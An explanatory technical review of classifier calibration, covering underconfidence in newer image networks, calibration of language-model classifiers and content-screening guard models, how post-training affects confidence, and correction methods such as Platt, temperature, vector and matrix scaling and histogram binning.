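Hekler and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, all six networks became less accurate. ECE rose for the older networks, as earlier studies had found, but fell for the newer ones.

This fall does not mean the newer networks estimated probabilities better on damaged images. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which narrows the gap between them in an underconfident network. For example, if corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 50% and its average confidence from 77% to 52%, the gap shrinks from nine points to two because the shift toward overconfidence offsets the original underconfidence.

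The same reasoning explains why a correction fitted on clean images can worsen calibration on corrupted ones. If temperature scaling raises this network's confidence to 86% on clean images, it might also raise it from 52% to 62% on the corrupted ones, where accuracy is still 50%. The gap between confidence and accuracy on those images would then grow from two points to twelve. Something similar happened to EVA at the two highest severity levels, where temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

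Two collections of real photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer images, gathered in the same way as the originals. The newer networks had an ECE 0.022 to 0.037 lower on it than on ordinary ImageNet, while the older networks had an ECE 0.016 to 0.051 higher. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The older networks were far worse calibrated on these, while the newer ones changed little and ConvNeXt improved slightly. This comparison puts ResNet at a disadvantage, because the selection guarantees that it will make many errors.

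Corrections fitted on ordinary ImageNet improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and they worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which were overconfident before correction, became better calibrated on both datasets.

### Medical images

The results on ImageNet did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and the Vision Transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them further on four medical datasets:

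| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the other two on all four datasets. Minderer and colleagues had found roughly the opposite on everyday photographs. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in medical images, but did not test this. The breast dataset is also so small that the ECE measured on it must be very uncertain.

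Corrections worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet but less well on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and its mixed version were the most reliable, perhaps because the more flexible methods need more data. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, calibration error rose along with classification error for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The fall in ECE on corrupted ImageNet photographs therefore depends on more than the network design.

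### Possible causes of the underconfidence

Hekler and colleagues did not investigate why the newer networks are underconfident. The six networks differ in structure, pretraining data, training method and regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. But some simple explanations are unlikely. Pretraining on a large collection cannot be enough, because the Vision Transformer had also been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. Pretraining by filling in hidden parts of images cannot be necessary, because BEiT and EVA were trained this way but ConvNeXt was not.

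The training loss alone is also an unlikely cause, because cross-entropy is a proper score with either a softmax or sigmoids.

Label smoothing is a better candidate because it changes the targets. With 1,000 classes and a common smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for every other class. The ideal output for a class with true probability p is then 0.9p + 0.0001. If a network's confidence would otherwise average 0.862, smoothing lowers the ideal average by 0.086, to about 0.776. That drop is close to ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094, though this may be a coincidence.

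Label smoothing improved the calibration of Kornblith and colleagues' ResNet-50, perhaps because the network had overfitted and smoothing offset its overconfidence. If a network overfitted less, the same smoothing would make it underconfident.

Image mixing could have a similar effect. Developers blend two training photographs, for example 70% of a dog and 30% of a cat, and set the targets to 0.7 and 0.3. These targets are reasonable for the blend, and unlike label smoothing, mixing does not change the ideal output for an ordinary photograph of a dog, which is still full confidence. However, a real network trained on blends may also become less confident about ordinary photographs. Separating the effects of mixing and label smoothing would require training the same network with and without each technique.

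### Two ways to classify with a language model

A language model can classify text in two ways. Developers can attach a new output layer, called a classification head, to the features the model computes for the last token (a word or piece of a word). The head can have one sigmoid output, a softmax or several independent sigmoids. Developers can instead keep the model's own output layer, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. They then ask a question in the prompt and read the probabilities of label words such as "yes" and "no".

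These two probabilities rarely add up to one, because the model also assigns probability to other words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore rescales them with a softmax over the label words alone. As with any two-way softmax, each label's rescaled probability is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other label's. A classification head whose weights are the difference between the two words' output weights would therefore give the same number.

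Rescaling the probabilities of the label words so that they sum to 1 keeps their ratio but discards their total. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.24 for one input, and 0.06 and 0.02 for another. The rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75 in both cases, but for the second input the model puts 92% of the probability on other continuations, perhaps a refusal or "It depends". The 0.75 alone doesn't show this, so it makes sense to record the total as well.

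The total also enters the loss if developers train the model to produce the label words. When the correct answer is "yes", the loss splits into two parts:

−ln p_yes = −ln(p_yes/(p_yes + p_no)) − ln(p_yes + p_no)

The first part is the ordinary two-class cross-entropy of the rescaled probability. The second part penalises probability on words other than the labels. For the second input above, the first part contributes 0.29 and the second 2.53 to the loss of 2.81, with a small difference due to rounding. Once the model has learned to answer only with label words, the second part is close to zero, and training works almost like training a head.

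### How wording and label choice change the result

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually treat "Yes" and "yes" as different tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.20, "No" 0.05 and "no" 0.15. The rescaled probability of a positive answer is 0.86 if we use the capitalised words, 0.57 if we use the lower-case words and 0.71 if we add up both forms of each answer. A space before the label can also affect the result. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts a space before the first token of every label to match how the model normally splits text, and cites evidence that this improves accuracy and calibration.

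Labels with several tokens require more computation. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, give the example of a bank's labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which both begin with "card", so the first token cannot distinguish them. They arrange all the labels in a tree that branches wherever the token sequences differ, and run the model at successive points in the tree. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. If "card" has probability 0.8 and "_arrived" has probability 0.6 after it, the label gets 0.48.

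The examples in the prompt also affect calibration. Dhar and colleagues tested Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on WildGuard, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. The model's calibration error was 0.465 with randomly chosen examples in the prompt and 0.249 with examples similar to the text it had to classify. Adding more examples usually raised accuracy but reduced calibration error only slightly, and on some tasks the error grew.

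Label format can also change which answers a model gives. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) trained the language model Mistral-7B to write patent categories in three formats. On a task where each patent could have several labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.262 with single letters, 0.277 with full names and 0.838 with a structured list. Much of the difference came from answers that the program could not read, so the difference does not measure calibration. A classification head avoids unreadable answers because it outputs numbers directly.

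### Measurements for heads and label words

Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured calibration for a head on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights. They trained only the head and some small added layers, leaving the original weights fixed. The softmax had an ECE of 0.094 on a task with five exclusive classes. On a task with several labels per patent, 14 independent sigmoids had an average ECE of 0.017.

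These two figures do not show that sigmoids are better calibrated, because the data and the definitions of the error differ. Most of the 14 labels do not apply to a typical patent, so most outputs are correctly close to zero and lower the average error, as Yousefiramandi and Cooney acknowledge. Both figures also come from a single training run, and the test sets had only about 400 and 533 documents, so noise could raise the ECE noticeably. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that automatic acceptance above a confidence of 0.9 would work without correction. The softmax's error of 0.094 is weak support for that, since it is about as large as ConvNeXt's before temperature scaling.

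Dhar and colleagues measured calibration for label words more broadly, testing three downloadable models on eight tasks, including medical questions, choosing software tools and detecting toxic text. For these models they averaged the results over several random runs, most with 300 test questions each. They also tested Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model available only as an online service, on four of the tasks. The table shows the average error, which they computed with a smoothed version of ECE that uses no bins.

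| Model | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.102 |

Qwen-3.5-9B was already fairly well calibrated on some tasks. Its error was 0.044 on medical questions when the examples were similar, but 0.184 on the WildGuard data. Calibration therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a low error on one task is weak evidence of a low error on another.

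*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a broad 2023 evaluation in which language models prompted to classify text were almost always miscalibrated and overconfident. It also warns that some papers use "calibration" differently, to mean removing a model's built-in preference for certain words in order to raise accuracy.

### Models that screen harmful content

Screening models, also called guard models, judge whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful. Most are language models trained to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine of them on 12 public datasets, using the rescaled probabilities of the label words. For requests, the models' average ECE ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. For replies, it ranged from 0.114 to 0.280. Several models gave most of their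 answers a confidence above 0.9.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of 12 existing models and their own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely those words are if the text is safe and how likely they are if it is unsafe. A sigmoid turns the difference between the two log-likelihoods into the probability that the text is unsafe. The table gives averages over seven datasets for some of the models.

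| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures, but its ECE was the lowest on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, for example, its ECE was 0.160, compared with 0.071 for Llama Guard 3. Its advantage is that it did not do very badly on any dataset.

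Llama Guard 4 shows why ECE alone is not enough to judge calibration. Its ECE was unremarkable, but its log loss was 1.69, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. It must have given some correct answers a probability extremely close to zero, which hardly affects the Brier score.

One of the seven datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic would have a calibration error on PHTest. When its output for "unsafe" is 0.1, 10% of the requests are harmful in ordinary traffic, but none are in PHTest. The error on PHTest therefore mainly measures how high a probability of "unsafe" a model gives to harmless requests. Granite Guardian 2B was right on only 28% of these requests and had an ECE of 0.65. The largest version of Google's ShieldGemma was right on 98% but still had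 an ECE of 0.12, which must come mostly from too little confidence.

Datasets also define harm differently, so a model that follows one policy can look miscalibrated against labels based on another. Published figures for the same model also disagree. For Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.139, about twice the figure from Lek and colleagues. For WildGuard, Liu and colleagues report 0.338 and Lek and colleagues report 0.206. Prompts, data preparation or the calculation of ECE may differ, so it is unsafe to rank models using figures from separate papers.

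Some of the errors come from reacting to the wrong part of the text. When Liu and colleagues gave the first Llama Guard a blank request, its probability for "safe" was 0.755. When the request was only the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 0.182, although the word alone is harmless. When they asked Llama Guard 3 to judge blank replies to real requests, its average probability for "safe" was 0.63 after harmless requests but 0.16 after harmful ones.

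Lek and colleagues found the same confusion with real replies. In 250 pairs, they attached the same safe reply to a harmless request and to a harmful one. With the harmful request, the average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for WildGuard and 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by only about 0.01 for ShieldGemma and 0.02 for NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging requests and replies.

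Liu and colleagues tried to remove such leanings by dividing each model's probabilities by those it gives to a blank input and then rescaling. For requests, this lowered the average ECE of the first Llama Guard from 0.285 to 0.258 but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. A blank input is safe, so a model that gives it a high probability of "safe" may be correct rather than biased.

A screening model can also have a classification head. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a reply and an optional image. It compares their combined features with a few learned examples of safe and harmful content, and a sigmoid turns the difference between the two similarity scores into one probability. Its ECE was 0.043, and 0.015 after temperature scaling. The model seems mildly overconfident, since its average confidence was 89.5%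 on text, where accuracy was 84.7%, and 83.5% on images, where accuracy was 79.9%. Its confidence still helped separate correct answers from errors. When it handed off the least confident half of cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Of that model's label-word probabilities, 99.8% were practically 0 or 1. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model reaches the verdict, so the probability describes how the text will continue, not how likely the verdict is to be right. When confidence is always close to 1, ECE is close to the error rate. Such scores also leave almost no room for choosing a threshold. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless content, the model kept about a tenth of its sensitivity.

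Averaging over several pieces of reasoning would give intermediate probabilities for some inputs, but most averages would still be close to 0 or 1. When Na had the model write its reasoning five times for each input, only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

### How post-training changes calibration

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, with cross-entropy as the loss. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harms their calibration even when it raises accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies from 2022 to 2025 with the same result.

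The stages of post-training affect calibration differently. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, again with cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the base version of Mistral-7B and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, for a version of Qwen3-4B on identical data, supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

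The losses explain this difference. Suppose that 70% of inputs of a certain kind have the label "yes", and the model answers "yes" with probability q. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the output towards certainty, even though the true probability is 0.7. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which weakens the effect.

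DPO can push just as hard. Its loss contains a constant β, and with two possible labels the expected loss is lowest when

new odds = original odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of pairs in which "yes" is the better answer. *Know When You're Wrong* used a β of 0.05 and, for classification, pairs of a correct and an incorrect label. With p = 0.7, the odds should grow by a factor of (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million. Training for a limited number of steps stops well short of this, but it moves the output in that direction. With β = 1 and even original odds, the ideal output would be exactly 0.7.

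The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is mixed. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that it can significantly degrade calibration. In that study, label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy. The kind of training data may explain the disagreement. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the model trained on labels for the same tasks it later performed, so it could learn from the cross-entropy loss how often each label is right. From general instruction data, a model learns a style of answering but gets little information about label frequencies in a particular task.

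Post-training can also make a model's confidence depend more on how a question or answer is presented. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than the base version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own than when the user supplies it.

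### Classification heads compared with label words

None of these studies measures calibration for both designs with the same model and data. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained both and found no significant difference in accuracy, but they measured calibration only for the head. They say the label-word design would need correcting, but did not test this. Na's two screening models learned from the same dataset but differ in underlying model and training objective, and Na gives no ECE for the one that writes out its reasoning. Lek and colleagues also ran LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary label-word classifier with the same weights. Its average F1 score fell from 0.860 to 0.792, but they did not report its calibration.

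ResponseGuard's low ECE and the much higher ECE of many label-word models are only suggestive, because the models were not trained in the same way. Developers trained ResponseGuard's output directly on its task's labels, whereas Dhar and colleagues used general assistants given only a few examples in the prompt. A fair test would start from one base model, train a sigmoid head and a pair of label words on the same data, and score the positive-class probability of both with the same function. Since the rescaled label words amount to a sigmoid and their loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy, any large difference would have to come from how training went.

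## Can miscalibrated outputs be corrected, and does the output design matter?

Developers recalibrate a trained network by using labelled data to fit a function that turns each output into a better-calibrated probability. They then apply that function to every new output.

The labelled data used to fit the correction must be new to the network. A network that has memorised its training set may be right on 99% of it but on only 80% of new cases, so a correction fitted to the training set would make the outputs far too confident on new cases. More generally, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) explain in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* that the network's outputs on its training data already depend on the training labels, whereas its output for a new input doesn't depend on that input's label.

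### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt introduced the first of these methods in 1999, for support vector machines. Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b to a single logit z:

corrected probability = sigmoid(a × z + b)

Developers can fit the same line by logistic regression to diagnose miscalibration, as in the sixth section, or to correct the outputs. When the line is used for correction, a slope below 1 makes the outputs less extreme, and a negative intercept lowers them all.

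Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides every logit by one fitted number T. With two softmax outputs, the probability of class 1 becomes

sigmoid(z₁/T − z₂/T) = sigmoid((z₁ − z₂)/T)

Temperature scaling of two softmax outputs is therefore Platt scaling of the logit difference, with a slope of 1/T and no intercept.

The missing intercept matters for the two-class model in the fifth section. Half of its outputs are 0.8, where the true frequency of class 1 is 0.7, and the other half are 0.2, where it is 0.1. The logits are 1.386 and −1.386, so any temperature gives outputs of the form c and 1 − c. The model's predictions are right 80% of the time overall, so the expected cross-entropy is

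−0.8 ln c − 0.2 ln(1 − c)

This is lowest at c = 0.8. The best temperature is 1, which changes nothing.

Platt scaling can repair the model. The true frequencies of 0.7 and 0.1 correspond to logits of 0.847 and −2.197, so a and b have to satisfy

1.386a + b = 0.847

−1.386a + b = −2.197

The solution is a slope of 1.10 and an intercept of −0.67. The outputs become 0.7 and 0.1, and the expected cross-entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.468.

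Any correction that treats the two classes alike has the same limitation as temperature scaling. For example, the fitted limits in *Probability Bounding* are symmetrical in two-class problems, so they would also leave 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged.

A developer can still correct a two-output softmax network with an intercept by subtracting one logit from the other and applying Platt scaling to the difference. But developers usually use temperature scaling for softmax networks, and it has no intercept, so the correction for a two-output network is more likely to lack one.

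An intercept can change the predicted class. In the example, the corrected probability is 0.5 when the original output is 0.65, so any case with an output between 0.5 and 0.65 would move to class 2. Such changes can improve accuracy. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, recalibrated a small network for detecting cancer in tissue scans. Its accuracy was 59.3% before and after temperature scaling, but 62.4% after Platt scaling.

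Some software, including scikit-learn, applies Platt scaling to the probability q instead of the logit. Berta and colleagues tested both versions and call the logit the more natural choice. No values of a and b allow sigmoid(a × q + b) to leave a calibrated model unchanged. With a = 4 and b = −2, probabilities near 0.5 barely change, but 0.99 becomes 0.88. A steeper curve that leaves both 0.5 and 0.99 unchanged turns 0.7 into 0.87.

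This may explain an odd result from Wenger and colleagues, who fitted Platt scaling to probabilities. One of their networks, which classified objects in traffic scenes, was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015, but Platt scaling and temperature scaling each raised its ECE to about 0.028.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, so it can correct opposite errors in different classes, such as those that temperature scaling left in Kull and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. It replaces the logit zₖ for class k with aₖzₖ + bₖ. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the original logits, plus an intercept.

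With two classes, these methods can produce exactly the same corrections. Only the difference between the corrected logits affects the probabilities, and in both cases it has the form

u × z₁ + v × z₂ + b

This is logistic regression on the two raw logits. If only the probabilities are available, ln q and ln(1 − q) can replace the logits, which gives beta calibration, a two-class method with three fitted parameters.

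For K classes, vector scaling has 2K parameters and matrix scaling has K² + K, so matrix scaling has far more parameters when there are many classes.

### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Each method above assumes a particular formula. Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the output rises, and fits the best non-decreasing step function. Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins and replaces each output with the observed frequency in its bin.

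Suppose there are ten calibration cases at each of four outputs:

| Output | Positive cases | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If each output has its own bin, histogram binning reverses the order of 0.4 and 0.6, even though the one-case difference between the two groups is probably noise. Isotonic regression avoids the reversal by merging the groups, but it then gives both the same probability.

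The next table compares the methods by size and by whether they can change the predicted class. For 1,000 classes, the histogram binning entry is based on correcting each class separately with 15 bins.

| Method | Fitted numbers | With 1,000 classes | Can change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 2,000, class by class | Yes |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 2,000 | Yes |
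| Matrix scaling | K² + K | 1,001,000 | Yes |
| Histogram binning | one per bin | 15,000 | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | depends on the data | depends on the data | Yes |

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods on about 1,800 combinations of dataset and model, most of them with tabular data. Smooth corrections did better than binning, and general-purpose learning methods such as boosted trees were not competitive. Their ranking uses the Brier score, which penalises a loss of detail as well as miscalibration. Suppose the correct output is 0.7 for half the cases in a bin and 0.9 for the other half. Binning replaces both with 0.8, which keeps the outputs calibrated but adds 0.01 to the average squared error in that bin.

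### How much calibration data the methods need

Methods with few parameters need little data. For the model with outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard error of the Platt intercept would be about 0.09 with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.28 with 100. Since the intercept is −0.67, even 100 cases would usually be enough to detect the bias towards class 1.

More parameters increase the risk of fitting noise. By a standard approximation for large samples, each unnecessary parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected cross-entropy on new data, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 5,000 cases and 100 classes, the total is about 0.0001 for temperature scaling, which has one parameter, and about 0.02 for vector scaling, which has 200. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, more than the number of cases, so the approximation no longer applies and overfitting is likely without a strong penalty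 on the parameters.

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reports that matrix scaling gave the best overall results of all the methods tried on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but that the fit did not converge on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Hekler and colleagues' more flexible corrections beat temperature scaling on ImageNet, but unlike matrix scaling, they do not need a large matrix of weights.

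### Correcting each class separately

A two-class correction method can also correct a network with many classes. For each class, the developer treats membership as a yes-or-no question and fits a correction to that class's output. The corrected outputs for a new input may not add up to one, so the developer usually then divides them by their sum.

Correcting each output separately suits independent sigmoids when several labels can apply to one input. Each output estimates the probability of one label, and these probabilities need not sum to 1, so no renormalisation is required. With genre labels, for example, correcting the output for comedy cannot affect the decision about romance.

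When classes are mutually exclusive, however, separate corrections can change which class comes first. They are also unreliable when a class has few calibration cases. Wenger and colleagues show how badly this can go. They corrected ImageNet networks using 1,000 images for 1,000 classes, so each class had one image on average. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
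| None | 0.761 | 0.044 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.761 | 0.034 |
| Platt scaling, class by class | 0.471 | 0.088 |
| Beta calibration, class by class | 0.479 | 0.225 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | 0.481 | 0.272 |

Missing classes can explain most of the lost accuracy. In a random sample of 1,000 images, a little over a third of the classes would have no image. Isotonic regression would set the outputs for those classes to zero, so the corrected network could never predict them. Losing that share of the correct predictions would lower the accuracy from 0.761 to about 0.48, almost exactly the accuracy Wenger and colleagues measured.

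The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where there were about ten images per class (1,000 in total). The accuracy of one network fell from 81.8% to 81.1% with Platt scaling and 80.5% with isotonic regression. But neither method improved the network's ECE of 0.066, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.044.

Wenger and colleagues' method fits one smooth curve and applies it to the logits of all the classes, so every image helps determine the curve. The method starts by assuming that the network is already calibrated, and departs from that assumption only as far as the data require. It hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the ECE was about the same as with temperature scaling, but for NASNet-A-Large, a more accurate network, it was 0.026, compared with 0.052 for temperature scaling.

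Temperature scaling can also correct the error from applying a softmax to sigmoid logits, but only for two classes. In that case the softmax doubles the logit, and a temperature of 2 exactly reverses the doubling. With three classes whose true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.81 restores the ratio of the first two and 1.23 restores the ratio of the last two, so no single temperature restores all three probabilities.

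### Matching the correction to the calibration claim

Gupta and Ramdas argue that class-by-class correction often does badly because the procedure does not match the form of calibration that people want. Checking top-label or class-wise calibration already means answering a set of yes-or-no questions. They propose correcting the network by splitting the calibration data in the same way:

- For confidence calibration, put all the cases together and fit one correction to the confidence, with "the prediction was right" as the label.
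- For top-label calibration, separate the cases by predicted class and fit one such correction in each group.
- For class-wise calibration, use all the cases for every class, fit a correction to the output for that class, and do not renormalise.

The first two procedures never change the predicted class, because they adjust only the number reported with it. Any two-class calibration method can be used for the fitting. Gupta and Ramdas fitted histogram binning on 5,000 images, using 15 bins with about the same number of cases in each. The Dirichlet calibration in their table of ResNet-50 results is matrix scaling of the log-probabilities with a penalty on the parameters.

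| Correction | Top-label error, CIFAR-10 | Top-label error, CIFAR-100 | Class-wise error, CIFAR-10 | Class-wise error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.0046 | 0.0022 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.114 | 0.0042 | 0.0020 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.019 | 0.322 | 0.0035 | 0.0066 |
| Binning by class, renormalised | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 |
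| Binning by class, not renormalised | – | – | 0.0028 | 0.0016 |
| Binning by predicted class | 0.020 | 0.143 | – | – |

Skipping the renormalisation cut the class-wise error by almost half on CIFAR-10. Binning sets the output for each class to an observed frequency, but the sum of these outputs varies from image to image, and dividing by it moves them away from those frequencies. Without renormalisation, the outputs for an image no longer add up to one. They can still be used to estimate how likely an image is to show a cat, but not for every decision that weighs several classes against each other.

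The top-label procedure failed on CIFAR-100 because it had too little data. With 5,000 images, 100 predicted classes and 15 bins per class, each bin had only about three images. Gupta and Ramdas prove that if every bin has at least k calibration cases, the expected error is at most √(1/(2k)), whatever the distribution of the data. For three cases this limit is 0.41, which is too large to be useful. Lowering it to 0.05 requires 200 cases per bin, or 300,000 in total if the 100 classes are predicted equally often. A single confidence correction with 15 bins would need only 3,000.

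*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) recommends a single correction for all classes when there are many of them. With 25,000 ImageNet images for calibration, a class-by-class correction has only 25 positive cases for each class. The single correction is fitted to whether each prediction is correct, so it uses all 25,000 images at once. If the network is right 80% of the time, 20,000 of them are positive and 5,000 negative. The paper calls this approach Top-versus-All and reports that it improved seven standard methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

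In temperature scaling, the approach changes only the loss used to fit T. Suppose the network predicts the wrong class with a confidence of 0.8. The new loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whatever probability the true class received. The ordinary cross-entropy would be 1.90 if the true class had a probability of 0.15, and 4.61 if it had 0.01. The new loss therefore fits T to the confidence alone, instead of making T a compromise across all the class probabilities, as cross-entropy does.

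The paper also states that a wrong prediction with a confidence above 0.5 always has a stronger effect on T under the new loss. This cannot be true in general, because the two losses are identical for two classes.

A single confidence correction keeps the predicted class but gives no usable probabilities for the other classes. Because it pools all the predictions, it too would leave the two-class model's outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged.

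### Calibrating on both raw outputs

Dyrland and colleagues fitted a correction to both raw outputs of a network, rather than to the difference between them, because the pair might carry more information about the class. Their network took an image of a molecule's structure and predicted whether the molecule was active against a certain protein. In the data, 9% of the molecules were active. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% to demonstrate the results.

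Their method estimates how often each class occurs near each pair of outputs, assuming only that the frequencies vary smoothly. It also shows how much the estimate might change with more calibration data. The fitting took at most 75 minutes and is needed only once per trained network. The corrected probability of "active" never exceeded 0.923, although the softmax came very close to 1 for some pairs.

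Dyrland and colleagues report the value of the resulting decisions rather than a calibration error. In one test, correctly identifying an active molecule earned 10 points and missing one lost 10. Correctly rejecting an inactive molecule earned 1 point, and a false alarm scored 0. With these values, the best threshold for classifying a molecule as active is a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05.

Choosing the class with the larger output missed 49 of the 326 active molecules and raised 97 false alarms. Using the corrected probabilities and the new threshold missed 12 and raised 380 false alarms. The average value per molecule rose from 1.52 to 1.64, compared with 1.82 for perfect classification.

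Much of this gain may come from the threshold, since the original method ignored the values. Dyrland and colleagues also tried using the softmax outputs directly with the best threshold. This usually beat choosing the larger output, but over many possible sets of values it did worse on average than their correction. They did not compare their method with Platt scaling of the logit difference, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the second raw output helped. In Berta and colleagues' tests, discarding the average logit did no harm, which suggests that the second output adds little.

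### Losses that lower confidence during training

Developers can also try to prevent miscalibration during training. Researchers introduced label smoothing in 2016 and focal loss in 2017, and later used both to reduce overconfidence. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the output for the correct class and γ is a constant. This reduces the weight of cases the network already gets right with high confidence.

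Neither label smoothing nor focal loss gives a proper score. For the 100 patients in the second section, the output for illness that minimizes the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.86 with label smoothing of 0.1, and to about 0.69 with focal loss and γ = 2. Both therefore improve calibration only if the network would otherwise be overconfident.

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, tested whether such losses are still useful after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ECEs of eight training methods differed by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network. After temperature scaling, they differed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Fitting one number, the temperature, could therefore provide most of the advantage in ECE.

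Their own method keeps cross-entropy as the main loss and adds a penalty when inputs with similar features get different outputs. The table shows test cross-entropy before and after temperature scaling for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and a small network on Covertype, a dataset of forest types.

| Training method | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Covertype, before | Covertype, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
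| Cross-entropy | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| Label smoothing | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.277 | 0.259 |
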